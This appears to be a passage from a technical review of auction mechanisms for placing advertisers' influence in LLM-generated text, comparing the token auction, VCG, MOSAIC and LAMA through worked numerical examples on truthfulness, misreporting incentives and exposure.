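The condition is demanding, however, because it requires every shift of 0.01 towards an under-represented token to be equally valuable, whether the token is the airline's name or a comma. It also implies that the last step towards the preferred distribution is worth as much as the first. Robust preferences require neither, since they don't assign monetary values to distributions.

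Suppose instead that advertiser 1 values the result at 3 × (1 − TV²). A perfect match is still worth 3, no overlap is still worth nothing, and the ranking of possible results in the running example is unchanged. But an improvement is now worth more when the result is far from a match than when it is close. Advertiser 1's best bid is about 1.46 against a rival bid of 1, and about 2.11 against a rival bid of 3. Because its best bid depends on the rival's, it has no dominant strategy and has to guess what the rival will bid. The ranking alone does not define a truthful bid, since it is the same under both valuations and would also be the same if a perfect match were worth 300 instead of 3.

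Dütting and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that their design "provides robust incentives for all" valuations compatible with the ranking. This is best read as a claim about payment monotonicity, which holds whatever the improvements are worth in money. Payment monotonicity does not determine what an advertiser should bid, and they do not prove that any particular bid is a dominant strategy.

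Later designs that aim for truthfulness start from explicit values. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, define truthfulness in terms of a reward that each advertiser assigns to every possible reply, and Liu and colleagues have advertisers report numerical values for the possible continuations at each token. In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) define the value as a number v times a measure of performance such as the click-through rate. They write down the Myerson payment, which involves an integral, but do not use it because calculating it exactly would require summing over all possible responses. Instead, each advertiser pays its bid times its expected performance. This takes one multiplication, but it gives a profit-maximising advertiser reason to bid less than its true value. The token auction deals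 only with distributions over the next token, so its version of the integral takes little computation, at least under the linear rule.

### Explaining a charge to several advertisers

Dütting and colleagues see stable sampling as practical because advertisers can understand what they paid for. With the seed fixed, only two tokens are possible for a given advertiser. The auctioneer could tell the airline that the next word is "fly", that it would have been "stay" with any bid below 1, and that the price is therefore 1. If the bid made no difference to the word, the advertiser pays nothing.

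The paper describes this as paying only for an improved outcome. That description again relies on the preferred distribution being the advertiser's true optimum. If an advertiser with p = (0.6, 0.4) and a rival with (0.8, 0.2) bid the same amount, then in one draw out of ten the advertiser pays to replace the token its own model favours with the other token.

The theorem guarantees a stable scheme for each advertiser separately, with the rivals' bids fixed. But the auctioneer draws only one token, and a single scheme that is stable for every advertiser at once may not exist. The paper proves this with an example with four possible tokens and two advertisers, who both prefer the distribution (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and can each bid 0 or 1.

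| | Advertiser 1 bids 0 | Advertiser 1 bids 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertiser 2 bids 0** | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| **Advertiser 2 bids 1** | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |

The rule is monotone, because each increase in a bid moves half of the probability from the first two tokens to the last two. When both advertisers bid 0, some seeds give token 1. If advertiser 1 raises its bid first, these seeds must switch to token 3, the only token that gains probability. They must stay there when advertiser 2 raises its bid, because a higher bid may not switch a seed away from an under-represented token. If advertiser 2 raises its bid first, the same seeds stay at token 1 and then switch to token 4 when advertiser 1 raises its bid. In either order, both advertisers end up bidding 1, so the same seeds would have to give both token 3 and token 4, which is a contradiction. A second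 counterexample, with three tokens, leads to the same contradiction for advertisers that want different tokens.

As a result, two advertisers who compare their bills could find that no single seed explains both. Suppose both bid 1 and token 4 comes up. Under a scheme that is stable for advertiser 1, the auctioneer would say that token 1 would have appeared without advertiser 1's bid. Under one that is stable for advertiser 2, it would say that token 2 would have appeared without advertiser 2's bid. Each explanation is sound by itself, but they can't both describe the same draw, because that draw would have to produce both token 1 and token 2 if neither advertiser had bid.

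Neither counterexample uses the linear rule. With two advertisers, that rule has a scheme that is stable for both. All its possible results lie on a line between the two preferred distributions, so a scheme that is stable for one advertiser works in reverse for the other, as the single seed did in the running example. The counterexamples do not show whether the linear rule has such a scheme with three or more advertisers.

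The average payments stay the same, because the formula for each advertiser uses only probabilities. An auctioneer can therefore skip the shared seed and charge a fixed amount for each token, equal to the average price over all the draws that produce it. In the running example, advertiser 1 would pay nothing for B and about 0.59 every time A appeared, including the times it would have got A with a bid of zero.

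## How the auction relates to VCG, and what later mechanisms change

The token auction requires less than VCG and guarantees less. VCG requires a money value for every outcome and must find the exact outcome with the highest total value, and it makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy. The token auction requires only a partial ranking and a monotone aggregation rule. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes incentive compatibility in the token auction as equivalent to monotone aggregation. This is correct if incentive compatibility means payment monotonicity and consistent aggregation, but not if it means that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, as it is in VCG.

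Dütting and colleagues mention VCG when discussing research on public budgets, where each participant proposes a way to divide the money and is less satisfied the further the result is from their proposal. If satisfaction depends on the sum of the absolute differences between the proposal and the result, every possible budget has a definite value to each participant, and VCG is truthful. They consider this assumption about satisfaction unrealistic for advertising text, but it allows a direct comparison of the token auction with VCG.

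### The two mechanisms on the running example

The figures below come from applying the definitions of both mechanisms to the running example, and are not from the paper. Each advertiser's value is v × (1 − TV), with v = 3 for advertiser 1 and v = 1 for advertiser 2, and both report honestly.

| | VCG | Token auction, linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.65, 0.35) |
| Total value | 3.4 | 3.1 |
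| Advertiser 1 pays | 0.6 | 0.382 |
| Advertiser 2 pays | 0 | 0.068 |
| Advertiser 1's net gain | 2.4 | 2.17 |
| Advertiser 2's net gain | 0.4 | 0.48 |

Moving 0.01 of probability from B to A raises advertiser 1's value by 0.03 and lowers advertiser 2's by only 0.01, so VCG selects advertiser 1's preferred distribution. Advertiser 2 would have had a value of 1 on its own and now has 0.4, so advertiser 1 pays the difference, 0.6. With two advertisers and values of this kind, the higher bidder always gets exactly the distribution it wants. VCG therefore doesn't blend the two models, although blending was the attraction of a joint text.

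The payment differs from VCG's because the distribution differs. If an auctioneer used the highest bidder's distribution and charged critical bids, advertiser 1 would switch 60% of the seeds from B to A by bidding 1. It would pay 1 for each of those seeds, or 0.6 on average across all seeds, which is the VCG charge.

If each advertiser's value is instead minus its bid times its loss KL(pᵢ‖q), the linear rule chooses the VCG outcome, because it minimises the bid-weighted sum of these losses and so maximises total value. Advertiser 2 would have no loss without advertiser 1, so VCG charges advertiser 1 for advertiser 2's loss at (0.65, 0.35), which is about 0.426. This charge can't be compared with 0.382, which measures value on a different scale, but the two have the same form. Replacing the total variation distance with KL(p₁‖q) in the token auction's payment integral gives 0.426. The linear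 rule is therefore efficient for some advertisers and inefficient for others, and an auctioneer can't tell which kind it has from robust preferences alone.

### What an advertiser gains by exaggerating

Soumalias and colleagues raise three objections to the token auction: an advertiser can manipulate the auction by misreporting its model, the advertiser may pay for early tokens whose meaning later tokens undo, and the advertiser's spending grows with the length of the text. They give no worked example of the first objection, but the running example provides one.

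Suppose advertiser 1 still bids 3 but supplies a model that reports the distribution (1, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.2). The linear rule then gives token A a probability of (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.8, which is what advertiser 1 wants. The payment formula uses the reported distribution, which is 0.8 away from the rival's rather than 0.6, so the average payment rises from 0.382 to 0.509. With v = 3, advertiser 1's net gain still rises, from 2.17 to 2.49. No other combination of bid and reported distribution gives it a higher net gain against this rival.

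Advertiser 2 can do the same by reporting (0, 1).

| Who exaggerates | Distribution | Advertiser 1's net gain | Advertiser 2's net gain | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (0.65, 0.35) | 2.17 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Advertiser 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 2.49 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Advertiser 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.89 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Both | (0.75, 0.25) | 2.21 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Each advertiser gains by exaggerating, whether or not the other does. If both exaggerate, the auctioneer collects two thirds more than it would from honest reports, and advertiser 2 bears most of the cost.

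VCG removes the temptation to misreport because it treats the preferred distribution as part of the report. With the total variation values, reporting (1, 0) would get advertiser 1 the distribution (1, 0) at a price of 0.8, for a net gain of 1.6 instead of 2.4. With the KL values, the false report would again produce (0.8, 0.2) and remove advertiser 1's own loss, but the VCG charge would rise to 0.83. With an honest report, its loss and charge total only 0.59. So whether averaging the models gives advertisers a reason to submit doctored ones also depends on the payments.

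Dütting and co-authors argue in defence that nobody understands language models well enough to profit from misreporting their probabilities. The example partly supports this. Advertiser 1 gains from exaggerating here because it knows how strongly its rival will pull the result in the other direction. Against a rival that bid only 0.1, reporting (1, 0) would push the result to (0.97, 0.03), well past what advertiser 1 wants, and cut its net gain from 2.79 to 2.28. An advertiser facing unknown rivals over dozens of tokens would sometimes overshoot. But it could exaggerate moderately, and learn from repeated auctions how much exaggeration is profitable.

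### Paying for text that later tokens undo

Soumalias and colleagues call the second problem exposure. In their example, an advertiser pays for the words "Planning your next vacation? For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via..." but then fails to get its brand name as the next token. A single "not" can do similar damage. The token auction cannot refund the advertiser because it settles each token separately.

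Dütting and colleagues justify this separation partly by assuming that language models do not plan ahead. The experiments on rhyme count against this assumption, but how strongly depends on what counts as planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* counts a model as planning only if it represents a later token in advance and that representation influences the token when it comes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that researchers can detect in a model from information that the model uses, and notes that earlier studies found the detectable kind in some models. *ParaScopes* (2025) discusses a rival "breadcrumbs" explanation, in which a model computes something for the present token that happens to be useful later. It also considers tracing circuits inside models to be some of the strongest evidence for real planning.

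The exposure problem would remain even if no model planned at all, because the airline, which pays, cares about the finished advertisement regardless of what its model represents.

The length objection applies to the example because advertiser 1 pays 0.382 for one token, so ten equally contested tokens would cost it about 3.82 and twenty about 7.64. If the whole advertisement is worth 3, a bid of 3 per token is far too high. Advertisers who expected ten such tokens could all divide their bids by ten, which would leave every distribution unchanged and cut every payment to a tenth, but they would have to predict the length and the amount of disagreement. The auctioneer also earns more from a longer text.

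### MOSAIC: a lottery over whole replies

MOSAIC, which Soumalias and colleagues propose instead, evaluates complete replies. It also adds a *reference model* that writes useful answers for the user. Under the linear rule, a lone advertiser gets its preferred distribution with any positive bid and pays nothing, whereas in MOSAIC it competes with the reference model and pays for shifting the reply away from what that model would write.

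The aim is to maximise the advertisers' total expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. A larger τ keeps the replies closer to what that model would have written. The best distribution gives a reply y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp( Σ rᵢ(y)/τ ),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the whole reply and rᵢ(y) is advertiser i's reward. This is the reinforcement-learning formula behind the log-linear rule, applied to whole replies instead of tokens. Nobody can compute it for all possible replies, so MOSAIC approximates it in three steps.

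1. A generating model writes M candidate replies. In the better version, this is the reference model with a short factual description of each advertiser added to its prompt.
2. Each advertiser reports its reward for each candidate.
3. The auctioneer draws one candidate at random, with weights proportional to exp(Σ rᵢ/τ) times the ratio of the reference model's probability to the generating model's. The ratio corrects for the fact that the generating model mentions brands more often.

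As M grows, the result approaches the best distribution.

Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG because it would have to find the exact optimum among all replies. An approximate optimum doesn't guarantee truthful reporting, because a false report might lead the search to a reply that is better for the advertiser. Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, add that exact VCG payments require calculating what would have happened without each advertiser, which takes too much computation to be practical.

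MOSAIC's payments, which follow a 1987 result by Jean-Charles Rochet, make honest reporting a dominant strategy for any number of candidates, for much the same reason as VCG's do. For a fixed list of candidates, the weights in step 3 exactly maximise expected total reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference weighting. With the adjustment that Soumalias and colleagues add to the payments, each advertiser's expected net gain equals the amount by which its rewards raise that maximum. MOSAIC is thus VCG applied to a sampled list, with a penalty term. The version that Soumalias and colleagues reject applies VCG to every possible reply.

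MOSAIC gives results close to VCG's for the three advertisements in the VCG example, which have total values of 10, 8 and 13. Suppose these are the candidates, the reference and generating models assign all three the same probability, and τ = 1. MOSAIC then chooses the joint advertisement with probability 0.946, and on average charges the airline 2.17 and the resort 2.72. VCG chose the joint advertisement with certainty and charged the airline 2 and the resort 3. MOSAIC approaches those figures as τ falls towards zero.

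In MOSAIC, advertisers report their rewards for finished candidate replies, so a misplaced "not" lowers the reward before anyone pays, and advertisers gain nothing by misreporting. MOSAIC can derive the rewards from an advertiser's model, as the logarithm of the ratio between that model's probability for a reply and the reference model's. But these probabilities don't determine how many dollars one unit of reward is worth, which advertisers express through their bids. The logarithms also add up over tokens, so spending may still grow with the length of the reply.

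Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 user queries, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random seeds, for 1,250 instances in total. The reference model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the advertisers' models were the same model with advertising instructions. When the prompt included descriptions of the advertisers, four candidates brought the reply closer to the theoretical optimum than twenty candidates did without descriptions, and twenty candidates with descriptions almost reached it. Without descriptions, the advertisers' rewards did not improve, because the candidates rarely mentioned a brand.

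This experiment compared MOSAIC with a plainer version of itself. The authors left out the token auction because, they said, it is not truthful and has a different objective, so the experiment can't show whether the token auction or MOSAIC produces better advertisements. By their formulas, a reply of 100 tokens with two advertisers requires 200 model evaluations in the token auction and 2,060 in MOSAIC with twenty candidates. However, MOSAIC can process the candidates in parallel, and the authors measured its total computing time as about that of five ordinary queries.

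### VCG with information about users

Four of the token auction's five authors returned to VCG in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024). The paper considers advertisers who know something about users as well as about their own preferences. An airline might know which users are likely to book, and that information could improve the text for everybody. Ordinary VCG fails here because the airline's report about users changes the mechanism's estimate of the other advertisers' values, which in turn changes the airline's own payment.

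Their solution is to choose the text from the reports but settle the payments later, after the platform has seen clicks, follow-up questions or other evidence of what users wanted. For language models, they subtract a penalty for distance from the platform's own model, such as KL divergence, and include it in each advertiser's payment. An advertiser can then do no better than report honestly if the others do, even after learning what they know. This guarantee is weaker than a dominant strategy, and it holds exactly only if the evidence reveals the truth, or if the evidence is right on average and values depend on it linearly. Soumalias and colleagues note that the paper does not consider how to implement such a mechanism in practice.

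### LAMA: weights that change as the text appears

Liu and colleagues return to single tokens in their Latent Advertiser Mixture Auction (LAMA). For every possible next token t, advertiser i reports Vᵢ(t), the value to it of the rest of the reply if t came next, after allowing for a penalty for departing from a reference model. LAMA turns these values into a distribution for each advertiser, with probabilities proportional to π_ref(t) × exp(Vᵢ(t)/β), where π_ref(t) is the reference model's probability of t and β sets the size of the penalty. Like the linear rule, LAMA draws the token from a weighted average of the advertisers' distributions, but it then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. An advertiser gains weight when its distribution gave the drawn token a higher probability than the weighted average did.

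With starting weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the distributions in the running example again combine to (0.65, 0.35). If A is drawn, advertiser 1's weight rises to 0.6/0.65 ≈ 0.92. If B is drawn, it falls to 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43. In the token auction, advertiser 1's weight would stay at 0.75 in both cases.

If each advertiser's distribution stays the same for the next token, LAMA produces a mixed text, with one A and one B, 32% of the time, compared with 45.5% for fixed weights. Choosing one advertiser at the start, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and letting its distribution generate both tokens would also give 32%. This equivalence holds for texts of any length, by the definition of the Bayesian update. LAMA therefore avoids accidental hybrids such as "Beta Hotel", unless one advertiser's own distribution would produce them, but it also loses the continual mixing of models that defines the token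 auction.

Two further rules deal with strategic reports and with exposure. The platform records the value each advertiser has reported for the text so far, and requires β ln Σ π_ref(t) exp(Vᵢ(t)/β), computed from the advertiser's next set of values, to equal it. This prevents an advertiser from suddenly claiming that every continuation has become more valuable. After an entry fee, each advertiser is charged or refunded at every token by the change in its weight times its reported value. For example, if advertiser 1's recorded value is 2, β is 1 and the reference model gives A and B equal probability, advertiser 1 pays 0.78 if A is chosen and gets back 1.04 if B is. An advertiser that loses its brand name at the crucial token would also get a refund.

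Liu and colleagues prove that an advertiser that has reported honestly so far can do no better than to continue, whatever the others report, and that an honest advertiser does not lose money on average. The result assumes that advertisers base their reports only on the text so far. Most advertisers can't compute such reports, so in the practical version the platform trains a model to produce them from advertising data. Advertisers then have to trust the platform's estimate of their values.

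LAMA also has only one winner. The final weights determine each advertiser's chance of receiving the sponsored link, and an advertiser without the link gets no value from the reply, even if the text mentions that advertiser. This excludes the case that motivated the token auction, in which an airline and a resort both benefit from one advertisement.

In the simulations, three advertisers competed for each search query about workouts, holidays or cars. "Welfare" is the winner's predicted value minus the penalty for departing from the reference model.

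| Mechanism | Welfare | Revenue | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 0.52 | 0.83 | 66.5 |
| Second-price auction among finished replies | 0.51 | 0.75 | 65.6 |
| MOSAIC | 0.44 | 0.53 | 60.4 |

LAMA has a large lead over MOSAIC in welfare, but this measure counts only the winner's value, while MOSAIC is designed to satisfy all advertisers at once. A more informative comparison is with the second-price auction, in which each advertiser submits its best complete reply and the one with the highest predicted value wins. Its welfare is within 0.013 of LAMA's, so most of LAMA's advantage over MOSAIC doesn't depend on auctioning tokens. LAMA's clearer gain is in revenue. The main comparison does not include the original token auction.

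Mirrokni, Paes Leme and Zuo, who worked on the token auction, also co-wrote *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* with Balseiro and others. That paper auctions something more familiar than influence over text. As Yun and colleagues describe it, the paper sells positions in generated content and models how ads there compete for users' attention.
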